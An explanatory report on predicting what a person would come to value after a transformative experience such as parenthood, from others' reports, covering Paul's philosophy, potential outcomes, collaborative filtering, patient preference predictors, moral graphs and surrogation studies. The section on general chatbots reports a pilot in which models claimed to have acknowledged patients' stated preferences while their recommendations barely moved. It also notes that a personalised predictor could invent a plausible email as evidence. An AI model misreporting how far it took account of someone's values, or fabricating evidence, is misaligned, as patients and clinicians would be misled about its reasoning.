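# Predicting what a person would come to value from people who have lived the experience

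## What it means to infer one person's future values from other people's

A childless woman of 31 asks an AI system whether she would be glad to have had a child. Nobody can look up the answer, because it depends on what she would value after some years as a mother, and she is not a mother yet and may never be one. The system has access to much of what other people have written, or told survey interviewers, about having children. It can work out what parents tend to care about, look for parents who resemble her, and reply that she would probably come to care about the same things.

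Friends, relatives and doctors have long reasoned this way, and not only about children. Migration, serious illness, religious conversion or a change of career can also alter what someone cares about, and a person who hasn't been through one of these often has little evidence beyond what people who have been through it report. Statisticians use the term imputation for filling in one person's missing answer from other people's answers. Here the missing answer is the person's post-experience values, meaning what she would care about, and how much, after living through the experience.

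### Transformative experience

The subject's main term comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, Paul defines such an experience as one that teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned without going through it, and also changes her core preferences, her goals and the way she lives. One change can happen without the other. For example, a first taste of Vegemite teaches a newcomer its flavour but doesn't change the rest of her life.

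Paul models the change in knowledge on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned all of colour science but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, puts the prospective parent in Mary's position. She argues that babysitting or spending time with nephews does not teach someone what parenthood is like, because these experiences differ in kind from having a child of one's own. Several philosophers disagree. Elizabeth Harman, for example, thinks that caring for a much younger sibling gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records, that parenthood may not be transformative for someone with that history. Whether an experience is transformative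 therefore depends on the person as well as on the experience, and the woman of 31 cannot assume that parenthood would be transformative for her.

Other people's reports are awkward to use because the experience changes their preferences. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's 2014 book, a reader has one chance to become a vampire, and all her friends have already become vampires. They love it and would never go back. Paul grants that their testimony is informative, but they now have vampire preferences, and the reader has to decide using her human ones.

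The two halves of the definition affect the inference differently. A woman can learn that mothers tend to put a child's welfare ahead of a promotion without knowing how that feels. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa defend a similar position in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), arguing that one can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. If they are right, not knowing what parenthood is like does not by itself prevent a prediction. She would want a prediction because her preferences will change. If her values were going to stay the same, she could consult them directly and would need other people only for the facts about sleep and money.

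### Satisfaction, values and endorsement

"Would I be glad?" combines three separate questions: how satisfied she would be with her life, what she would value, and whether she would endorse having had the child when she looked back.

Survey data on parents show different patterns for life satisfaction and for meaning. *Parenthood in Europe* (Hudde and Jacob, 2025) analysed answers from more than 43,000 people in 30 countries in the European Social Survey. According to the University of Cologne, interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole and whether they generally felt that what they did was worthwhile. The link between satisfaction and having children in the household varied by gender and country, and tended to be more negative for parents in harder circumstances. The link with meaning was positive for women and men, whatever their social position or country.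 In the Nordic countries, parents scored higher on both measures. These comparisons between parents and other people do not establish that having children caused the differences, and a sense of meaning does not specify what someone cares about. Still, an AI system using only the satisfaction figures would give some women a more negative answer than one using only the meaning figures, even if both interpreted their data correctly.

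Endorsement is different again. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) points out that being glad one did something is a preference for what happened over what would have happened otherwise, rather than a feeling of happiness. In her smallest example, she can spend an evening either working on a paper or going to a film. She predicts that the next day she will be glad she worked. That prediction can be true even if she would have enjoyed the film more.

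A person can also come to endorse a choice without changing her general values. In Harman's example, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of conceiving a child. She knows that an early birth will make a good education harder to get and may leave her with a less fulfilling working life. She also knows that she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. She need not stop valuing education or start valuing early motherhood as a way of life. She could advise every other fourteen-year-old to wait and still be glad she had her son, because she is glad about him in particular.

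This makes endorsement alone a poor guide to choice. Harman notes that in several of her cases the person can predict that she will be glad whichever way she chooses. If "I'll be glad I did it" were always a sufficient reason, the girl both should and should not conceive. The woman of 31 may also be glad either way. It could be true both that nearly all mothers are glad they had their children and that nearly all childless women of 50 are glad they did not.

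### The outcome that nobody observes

She can compare the two lives on one question, such as how much she will care about her career at 45, on a scale from 0 to 10. Y1 is the answer she would give if she had had a child, and Y0 is the answer she would give if she had not. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the effect of the child on her is Y1 minus Y0.

A woman's Y1 can be observed only if she has the child and her Y0 only if she does not, so one of the two is always missing. Paul and Healy stress in *Transformative Treatments* (2018) that this is not a design flaw that a larger sample could fix, because no instrument can measure how the same person would have fared in a life she did not lead. Asking her does not help much either, because a mother can only guess who she would have been without children. Researchers therefore estimate the average effect for a group instead,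 which is the mean of Y1 minus Y0 over a stated population. A trial that assigned the experience at random would yield this average, because the group without the experience would show how the other group would have fared, on average, without it.

Different changes in individuals can produce the same average. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the people in each arm of such a trial score 5 and half score 8. The experience may have changed nobody, or it may have raised every 5 to an 8 and lowered every 8 to a 5. The averages and the full sets of scores would be the same in both cases.

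Paul divides parents into Lucky Parents, who are better off with the child than they would have been without, and Unlucky Parents, who are worse off. She divides the child-free in the same way. If the outcome is overall well-being, Lucky Parents and Unlucky Child-frees are the people whose Y1 exceeds their Y0. Paul then cites surveys in which parents with children at home report, on many measures, lower average life satisfaction, and concludes that there is little or no evidence that Lucky Parents greatly outnumber Unlucky ones. Her caution is reasonable, but such surveys could not have shown whether they do, because parents and non-parents may have differed before any child arrived. Even a perfectly measured average effect would not reveal the sizes of the groups. If seven people in ten gain one point each and the other three lose four each, the average effect is minus half a point, although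 most people are better off.

Writing Y1 as a single number is also a simplification. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a blog post, discusses a conference talk in which Spiegelman objects that real outcomes involve chance. This applies to parenthood because, as Paul (2014) observes in *The Transformative Experience*, a parent's attachment depends heavily on the particular child. At 31 the woman has no particular child to ask about, so the best available answer about her Y1 is a spread of possibilities.

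### The inference as an argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning behind the AI system's reply runs as follows.

1. People who have had a child report certain values.
2. Their reports are accurate.
3. The people who report are representative of the people who would have a child.
4. This woman is like them in the respects that matter.
5. So, if she had a child, she would come to hold these values.

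The more the reports disagree, the less certain the conclusion can be. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in simplified form, supposes that 95 per cent of new parents would prefer to be childless again. A prospective parent should then think she has a 95 per cent chance of ending up with that preference. The conclusion also applies only to Y1. To learn what difference a child would make to her values, she also needs to make the same kind of inference from the reports of people who stayed childless.

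Even gathering the reports (step 1) involves a choice about whether to ask about satisfaction, values or endorsement. That choice may be hard to trace with an AI system, and the section on how AI systems make the inference explains how they get from reports to a reply. The section on whether people who have lived an experience report it reliably covers the accuracy of the reports (step 2). It also covers the experiments on surrogation, which means predicting one's own reaction to an experience from the reported reaction of someone who has already had it.

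Step 3 fails if the people who fared badly are missing from the data, or if those who had children were the ones who expected to benefit. These problems are covered in the sections on who is missing from the data and on lotteries and natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who has the experience. The section on advice that changes who has the experience covers a related problem with the same step. If many women act on the same prediction, the mothers who report in twenty years will be a different sort of people from those who report today.

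Whether she is like the people who report (step 4) depends on which respects matter. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives an example, again in the encyclopedia's account, in which 50 per cent of people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who does not yet know whether she will have an epidural does not know which figure applies to her. The sections on choosing the group of similar people and on how far individual differences can be predicted cover how much better data can help with this problem. Paul suspects that its help will be limited, because placing oneself in the right group takes a kind of self-knowledge that one lacks before the experience. The report then uses migration as a worked example of the whole chain.

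None of this yet bears on what the woman should do. For that the argument needs a premise of another kind:

6. The prediction in step 5 should count in her decision.

She could accept everything up to step 5 and reject this. Paul imagines a contented child-free person who sees this as part of who she is, and who learns from all the research and all her friends that as a parent she would rate parenthood far above her present life. If she acts to maximise her later satisfaction, she replaces her present self with one whose values she does not share. Harman formulates a principle that might seem to justify this choice: a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and will not then be in a worse position to know or to evaluate. Harman's test cases raise doubts about the principle. For example, someone who joins the Army Reserves in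 peacetime may come to prize toughness and respect for authority because the army has instilled them, but Harman denies that this foreseeable approval is a good reason to enlist.

Paul and Healy argue that experiments cannot show whether an experience brings out values a person already had or replaces them with new ones. They describe a trial that randomly assigns students to an economics course, after which the students who took it are more selfish. The course may have replaced their preferences, or it may have removed something that had kept them from acting on preferences they already had. The data are consistent with both explanations, and we cannot determine which is right from the students' own testimony. Paul and Healy also hold that, where preferences are replaced, the untreated group is no longer a proper comparison. That conclusion seems too strong for a forecast, because we can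 predict what the woman would say she values at 45 without knowing whether motherhood uncovered those values or created them. The distinction matters much more in step 6, since a woman of 31 has more reason to heed values she already holds than values that would displace them.

Step 6 involves two disputes, each with its own section. One is whether predicting a person's values from a group wrongs her. The other is whether acting on the prediction overrides her own choice. Paul's argument from authenticity implies that it does, which Paul's critics deny.

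## How AI systems make the inference

An AI system can use other people's reports to make a prediction about one woman in several ways, which differ in how much of the reasoning an outsider can check. An outsider can inspect every number in collaborative filtering, the method behind many film and shopping recommendations, but almost none in a general chatbot. Medical ethicists have also proposed tools for predicting what an unconscious patient would want, and researchers have tried to measure how often such predictions are right.

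### Collaborative filtering

The method starts from a table in which each row is a person and each column is something people can rate. Most cells are empty because nobody has rated everything. On a film service, the columns are films. For the 31-year-old woman, the table would cover questions such as how much she cares about her career, from 0 to 10. Each question would have two columns, one for people's answers before having a child and one for their answers some years afterwards. She has filled in her "before" columns, and the system has to predict her missing answer under "career ambition after parenthood".

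The simplest version looks for neighbours. The system compares her row with each parent's row, using the questions both have answered, and gives every parent a similarity score between 0 and 1. It then averages the parents' ratings in the empty column, counting each rating in proportion to that parent's similarity to her. Suppose three parents have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and rate career ambition after parenthood at 3, 5 and 8:

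(0.9 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 8) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 8.1 ÷ 1.8 = 4.5

A plain average of the three ratings would be 5.3. The weighted figure is lower because the parent most like her also now cares least about a career. Swapping the 0.9 and 0.3 weights would raise the imputed rating to about 6.2, even with the parents' ratings unchanged.

Larger systems often use a factor model instead, which replaces the search for neighbours with a formula:

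predicted rating = overall mean + person term + item term + (person factor × item factor)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the mean of all ratings in the table is 6. The woman tends to give ratings half a point above other people's, so her person term is +0.5. Parents rate career ambition lower than most other things, so its item term is −1.2. The last part captures what is particular to her. If her factor is 0.8 and the item's factor is −1, their product is −0.8, and the prediction is 6 + 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 4.5. Real systems use many factors and add up the products. Nobody specifies what each factor stands for. The system adjusts all the numbers together until the formula comes as close as possible to the ratings already in the table, usually with a penalty on large values to avoid fitting noise.

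### The column that is empty for a reason

A film service could in principle fill any empty cell by persuading a subscriber to watch the film. In the parenthood table, the "after" column is empty for everyone without a child, and the reasons it is empty are related to what it would have contained. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything the table records.

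Suppose 200 women gave the same answers as her to every "before" question. If all of them had children, 100 would end up rating career ambition at 7 and 100 at 3. Some of them suspect which rating they would end up giving, and this affects whether they have children: 75 of the women who would end up at 3 have children, but only 25 of those who would end up at 7 do. The mothers' average rating is then 4, whereas the average would have been 5 if all 200 had become mothers. No similarity score can correct this, because the women's answers in the table are identical.

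The usual test of such a system would miss the error too. Developers hide some of the known ratings, ask the system to predict them, and count how close it comes. Every known rating in this column comes from a parent, so a system could pass with full marks by predicting the mothers' average of 4, and still be two points too low, on average, for the women without children, who would have averaged 6. (The section on who is missing from the data takes up this kind of bias in general.)

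Another difficulty is that many surveys ask each person only once, so the system has to compare what the woman says now with what parents say after the change. It will closely match her with a mother who is still as keen on travel and promotion as she is, but not with one who had the same outlook at 31 and has since lost it. The method therefore favours the parents whom parenthood changed least, and predicts that the woman will not change much either. Avoiding this requires data that follow the same people from before the experience to after it.

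### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Doctors also have a missing preference to fill in when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. Most American states direct them to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. In these studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered the same hypothetical scenarios. The patients said what they would want, and the surrogates guessed the patients' answers. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

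Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that anyone would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. They suspect that these scenarios were easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates' accuracy was higher than their overall 68 per cent.

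A fixed rule can predict as accurately as a husband or a daughter, so an accuracy figure shows knowledge of individuals only to the extent that it exceeds what the majority answer would score on the same questions. In one national survey that the paper cites, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A system that gave this answer for everybody would be right three times in four on that question, but wrong about everyone in the minority.

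The idea of replacing the fixed rule with a statistical model goes back to the same 2007 work, although people usually credit it to Annette Rid and David Wendler, according to the review *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Rid and Wendler call it the patient preference predictor. Their *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014) describes the survey it would need. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions. Most cover the respondent's characteristics, such as age, education, religion, mood, attitudes to death and valued activities. The rest present treatment scenarios that specify the patient's existing impairment, the burden of treatment, and the state it might leave the patient in, including how likely that state is and how long it would last. A model would then learn which characteristics go with which choices. For an unconscious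 57-year-old woman with a college education and a less than 1 per cent chance of meaningful recovery, it would return the choice that people like her tend to make.

Georg Starke and colleagues describe the first machine-learning version of a patient preference predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. The model's mean accuracy was 70.6 per cent, which they judged to be on a par with or better than typical estimates for surrogates. Those estimates come from other studies that asked different questions, so the comparison is loose. To show that the model is more accurate than relatives, a study would need to have the participants' own relatives predict their answers to the same questions.

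There is also a limit to any such score, because a predictor cannot consistently match answers that respondents would not consistently repeat. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, points out that people's preferences about future medical decisions are only 60 to 80 per cent reliable.

### A model of one patient

Critics objected that demographic averages are the wrong basis for deciding about an individual (discussed in the section on whether acting on predicted values overrides the person's own choice). Partly in response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would take a large language model, which has learned to continue text from a vast body of writing, and train it further on one person's material. This might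 include emails, blog posts, health records, transcribed talks with a doctor, or answers to questionnaires. They could give medically relevant items more weight by repeating them in the training. The trained model would answer questions about treatment roughly as the patient might have, and would also estimate how sure she was and how far she wanted her family involved.

The P4 was hypothetical in 2024, so its accuracy had not been measured. Earp and colleagues relied on evidence that language models can predict film ratings and survey answers, and conceded that it was "no small leap" from those predictions to decisions about life and death.

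Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks this inference cannot work. In her view, a P4's output should match what the patient would have chosen and rest on evidence of the patient's own values, since otherwise it is just a population-based predictor. If the patient's writings contain such evidence, the family and doctors would be better off reading it. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. For example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films also tend to refuse life support. A guess based on that pattern might be right, but it would have nothing to do with what the patient cared about, and it would look just like a well-founded answer.

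Marchegiani's main example in the later part of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be paralysed if she survives. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and her messages often express that view. Recently she has confided doubts to a close friend while still telling her family what they expect to hear. A model that learns from how often she expressed each view will probably reproduce the old one. It also loses the date of each remark, the person she was talking to, and whether she was joking. Marchegiani would rather use AI to search the messages and quote the relevant ones on both sides of the question, with date and source. She admits that this exposes more of the patient's private life, and other people's.

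Starke and Ralf Jox had raised part of this argument before her article appeared, and Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) had already addressed it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They treat a model's tendency to fall back on majority views as a technical problem. How strongly a model reflects its general training depends on how many layers developers retrain and for how long, and only experiments can show where the balance falls. They also expect that a P4 could give reasons, for instance by citing an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. This comes quite close to what Marchegiani wants, provided the email is real. The model could make up a plausible email, so someone would have to check that it exists.

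The weakest point in the dilemma is its assumption that evidence is either there to be read or absent, and neither of these replies addresses it. Collaborative filtering uses a different sort of evidence. It can predict whether a person will like a film she has not seen from all her ratings taken together, even when no single rating would be enough. A patient's past choices might be informative in the same way, and a tired relative would not see the pattern in a list of quotations.

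In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could predict patients' choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5 per cent of 20 new ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With only five examples, it predicted 53 per cent. It could not have retrieved the answers to the 20 questions, because they were not in the material it was given. However, the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' responses. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group describes the earlier data as homogeneous and writes that it was still unclear whether language models can predict choices when patients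 really differ from one another.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt language models in particular. Researchers showed several models 20 of a respondent's own decisions about who should receive a kidney and asked them to predict further ones. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was about 82 per cent accurate when respondents had to choose, and 76 per cent when they could also decline to choose. The decisions therefore contained a pattern that a simple method could learn but the language models did not. Marchegiani's claim that a P4 can do nothing beyond quotation seems too strong, but the case for building one from a language model also seems weaker.

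Supporters of the P4 often cite a more impressive figure from a study by Park and colleagues. The researchers interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as they matched their own two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the model would have matched 68 per cent. Both sides of the P4 dispute have described this ratio as accuracy of about 85 per cent, though Earp and colleagues explain the difference later in their article. Marchegiani adds that Park's model was given the transcript when it answered, whereas a P4 would be trained on years of messages and could not look them up.

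NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page reports that an early prototype of a P4 being developed in Singapore agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time. This is the developers' own figure, and it can be compared with the 68 per cent for surrogates only if surrogates have answered the same questions.

### Lived and imagined illness

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining an illness. The patients in the surrogate studies answered questions about comas and strokes they had not had. Rid and Wendler's survey would ask a cross-section of adults about incapacity. It would record whether they had recently been in hospital or intensive care, but only as one more characteristic for the model. A P4 would learn mainly from what a person wrote while she could still write. Cheng's synthetic patients are a partial exception because they were based on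 answers from people with a history of cancer, though these people were also choosing between hypothetical treatments.

This is less of a defect than it seems, because the designers want to know what the patient valued when she was last able to decide. A healthy person's view of a coma is the right kind of evidence for that, and for a permanent coma it is the only kind. Earp and colleagues mention transformative experience as an obstacle to checking the predictions, because the illness may change a patient so much that her answer after recovering no longer shows what she would have said before it.

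The woman of 31 needs what they want to exclude, which is information about other people. She is asking what she would value after the change, and her own emails cannot contain the answer. A personalised predictor could learn from the emails what she is like now, and perhaps which parents once resembled her, but it would have to take the rest from other people. Marchegiani objects that a P4 without relevant data falls back on the population, and this would be true of every prediction it made about her. A score of 70 per cent for predicting what people say about an imagined illness also does not show how well a system would predict what they say after a real one.

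Earp and colleagues also concede to a critic, Schwan, that a predictor should aim at the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, which may differ from the one she would actually choose. Someone with a morbid fear of needles, for example, might refuse a drip that she has good reason to want. This complicates the figures even for patients, because all the tests above score a system by whether it matches people's choices, and a system that did what Earp and colleagues now recommend would score lower for it.

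### Moral graphs

A different way to use other people's experience is to ask them which values are wiser. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed this method, called moral graph elicitation, in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024) to decide which values a language model should follow when it gives advice. They tried it on 500 Americans with deliberately divisive questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion.

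A chatbot first asks each participant what they would pay attention to in a particular situation, and writes up the answer as a short description of a value. Participants then read stories about someone who has moved from one value to another in that situation, and say whether the person has become wiser. If they say yes, this is recorded as an arrow from the old value to the new one. The value ranked wisest for the situation is one that many people have drawn arrows to, including from values that also have arrows pointing to them.

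With parenthood as the context, an arrow might run from "keep every option open" to "be someone a child can rely on". This would be of some use to the woman of 31, since it compares an outlook she may hold now with one she may come to hold. But it isn't a forecast, because people can agree that a value is wiser without it being the one most parents end up with. The method also doesn't require anyone to have lived by both values. Klingefjord and colleagues report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top without anyone having marked those people as experts. That is encouraging, but the voters were judging stories, and a persuasive story about growing wiser through motherhood may win votes from people who have never raised a child.

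### General chatbots

The woman in the example is unlikely to have access to any of these tools. She will ask a general chatbot, which has no table of parents and no list of neighbours. Training adjusted the underlying model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing, some of it by parents describing what happened to them. The chatbot's reply to her draws on regularities the model learned from that writing. It is also shaped by later rounds of training, in which developers reward some kinds of reply over others. The reply is still an imputation from other people's reports, but nobody can say which people's reports contributed to it or how much each one counted.

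The parents who wrote about their lives in the training text are a self-selected group. A mother who posts two thousand words about regretting her children had a reason to write, as did the one who runs a blog about how they gave her life a purpose, and millions of others wrote nothing. A survey at least has a response rate, but the training text has no equivalent. The training text also mixes parents' accounts with novels, advertisements and the opinions of people who have no children, and an answer might draw on any of them.

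She also cannot recover the range of parents' experiences by asking the same question ten times. *Who Gets the Kidney?* concludes that the random variation in a model's replies does not approximate the variation among human beings. Wording also matters. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, whom Earp and colleagues quote, notes that features with no bearing on the content, such as politeness, regularly have substantial effects on what models produce. Two women with the same history could get different predictions because one phrased her question more politely.

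She can at least tell the chatbot what she cares about now. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how much difference this makes in a medical setting. He gave four models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) two case descriptions based on real notes about American Medicaid patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. He added a sentence to each description, either stating a preference, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, or saying that the patient had stated none. Testing 12 preferences and the neutral version on both cases with all four models made 104 trials. Each model recommended a treatment and scored its own recommendation from 1, the most conservative, to 5, the most aggressive.

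In every trial with a stated preference, the models reported having acknowledged it, but their scores moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. The largest possible shift is four points, so this is 13 to 27 per cent of the maximum, which agrees with the index Basu reports elsewhere in the paper. His figure of 3 to 7 per cent seems to be a mistake. Where a preference clearly pointed towards more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's scores moved in the expected direction every time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so in five cases out of eight. GPT-5.2's scores shifted slightly less when it had to list the patient's values before reasoning.

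This small pilot used two cases and ran each condition once, and no clinician checked whether recommendations the models rated 3 were really more aggressive than those they rated 2. It also had no standard for how far a recommendation should move. A patient with chest pain who dislikes side effects may need much the same tests as one who doesn't mind them, so a modest shift could be correct. The pilot therefore suggests but does not prove a gap between what the models reported and what they did.

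The difference between models is harder to explain away. When the patient had stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. That 1.5-point difference is larger than the average effect of anything the patient said. Basu's patients could at least state their preferences, but a woman asking what she would value as a mother can't state those of her later self, so nothing corrects the model's defaults on that part of the question.

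## Whether people who have lived an experience report it reliably

Any prediction for the woman of 31 depends on what parents report about parenthood. If the reports are wrong (step 2 of the argument), a better algorithm will only reproduce their errors more accurately. Psychologists have mostly tested reports of feelings, not values, by checking whether one person's reaction to an event predicts another's. The results support the reports more than most people expect.

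### Asking a stranger

In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues sent women students on five-minute speed dates with male students. Before the date, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. The others saw only the rating, from 1 to 100, that another woman had given her own date with the same man. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then saw the information she had missed, went on the date and rated it. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), predictions based on the other woman's rating had 49 per cent less error than those based on the photograph and profile.

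The number of women is 25 in the abstract but 33 in both Time and National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. There were eight men, so eight of the women probably supplied the first ratings and the other 25 made the predictions. That leaves only about a dozen women in each group.

In the second, larger experiment, 88 students wrote a story that they believed a peer would use to classify them as one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being classed as each one. The other half learned only how one earlier student had felt on being classed as type C, the unflattering one. The researchers then told every student that they were type C. Students who knew only the earlier student's reaction made errors 63 per cent smaller in predicting their own feelings than those who had read the descriptions.

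Most people did not believe this. Three-quarters of the women thought the profile would have served them better for the date they had just been on, and 84 per cent thought it would for a future date with another man. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) notes that both groups still wanted the photograph and profile next time. A separate panel of 63 students who heard about the personality experiment also expected the descriptions to give better predictions.

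The speed-date design may have somewhat exaggerated how well a stranger's rating predicted a woman's own. Every woman had seen the stranger's rating before her date, which may have moved her own rating closer to it.

A stranger's reaction helps most when it reflects something the forecaster wouldn't have thought of. In an earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, people won a prize and then had to do a tedious task. People who knew what the prize was predicted their later feelings badly, apparently because they imagined winning it and forgot about the task. People who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted well, because that person's report already reflected the boredom of the task. Similarly, a mother's rating of her week reflects chores such as laundry, which a forecaster might overlook.

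Gilbert and colleagues set out the limits of the method in a passage that Bownds (2009), in a blog post also called *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, reproduces. Surrogation beats imagination when people differ little and imagination errs a lot, and loses when the opposite is true. A little algebra makes this more precise. Suppose people's reactions vary around the group average with a standard deviation of σ, and the woman takes one randomly chosen stranger's reaction as her forecast. Her average squared error is 2σ², because she and the stranger each differ from the average. With the mean of n strangers it is

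σ² × (1 + 1/n)

Asking strangers is more accurate than relying on her own imagination if this is smaller than the average squared error of her imagination. If σ is 10 points on a 100-point scale, her typical error (the square root of the formula) is about 14 points with one stranger and about 10 with a thousand. More strangers will not bring it below 10 unless she can pick people who resemble her. An AI system with millions of accounts therefore has a smaller advantage over one frank acquaintance than one might expect from the number of accounts, at least if the acquaintance is typical.

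### From five minutes to twenty years

Parenthood is very different from a speed date. The earlier woman had no stake in her date, and she had met the same man the next woman was about to meet. A mother is reporting on years of her life, has arranged much of it around her child, and has a different child from the one the woman of 31 would have. Gilbert raised a similar problem when Time asked him about choosing a spouse. He suggested that only someone who had already been married to the same person could really help, then objected that he was quite different with his second wife, so his first could not have predicted her experience. He added, laughing, that he was almost certainly falling for the biases he studies.

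The dates also didn't change anyone's values. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* connects this research to choices such as parenthood by arguing that measures of happiness can stand in for what Paul calls subjective value. If so, surrogation could help answer the woman's question about satisfaction, but not the question of whether she would care less about promotion.

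The follow-up work is encouraging, but much of it comes from the same researchers. In their final report to the American National Science Foundation, reproduced by Grantome, they say that they repeated the result with a Korean sample and that friends' reactions were no more useful than strangers'. In *Predicting What We Will Like*, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), again including Gilbert, conclude more cautiously that a stranger is sometimes as good as a friend. Because the original groups were so small, an independent repetition of the speed dates with a few hundred people would be stronger evidence than either.

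Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, asked 591 people, nearly all students, to predict how happy they would be after a year with a medical condition. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with an unnamed condition rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. A third group got both, which is more realistic because people rarely hear how someone felt about an event without knowing what the event was. People who saw only the description predicted the least happiness and people who saw only the average rating predicted the most, but even they expected to be less happy than 6.5.

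In later studies, Walsh and Ayton used an invented disease, "piciloma", so that nobody would have prior ideas about it, and raised the number of patients behind the average from 10 to 1,000. The larger sample made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the figure, which suggests that an AI system may not be more persuasive because it has heard from more people. But nobody in these studies went on to develop the disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that the real patients' 6.5 was also the right answer for the students. Their results show how much people believe such reports, but not whether that much belief is justified.

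### When the scale changes with the person

Gilbert told Lambert, in *Pleasure by Proxy*, that a surrogate's experience has to be recent, because people are poor at remembering how happy they were. He thinks they can accurately report how happy they are now. On this advice, the woman of 31 should ask mothers about their present lives. But a mother has to rate her present happiness on some scale, and having a child may have changed how she uses it.

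Health researchers call this response shift. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response Shift Results of Quantitative Research Using Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, distinguish three forms, following a 1999 definition by Sprangers and Schwartz:

- Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rates his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6, so his improvement shrinks from three points to one.
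- Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life counts. A mother's answer about her quality of life might once have depended mainly on her work and now depend mainly on how her son is doing at school.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the question means to her. "Health" might have meant fitness at 31, and mean being able to look after someone at 40.

Recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation overlap in patients' own accounts. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 studies that used interviews and other qualitative methods, links recalibration to comparisons with people in worse health or with one's own earlier state. Reconceptualisation often appeared together with reprioritisation.

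Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies that followed patients over time. Of these, 130 detected response shift at least once, but the studies tested 4,868 possible effects, about 32 each, and detected only 793 (16.3 per cent). Most median effects for recalibration were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, while those for the other two forms rarely exceeded 0.15. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a typical recalibration changes them by 4 to 6 points and a typical change of priorities by no more than about 3. These sizes may be overestimates, because the review could calculate them for only 1,130 effects, and the detection rate among those was nearly three times the overall rate.

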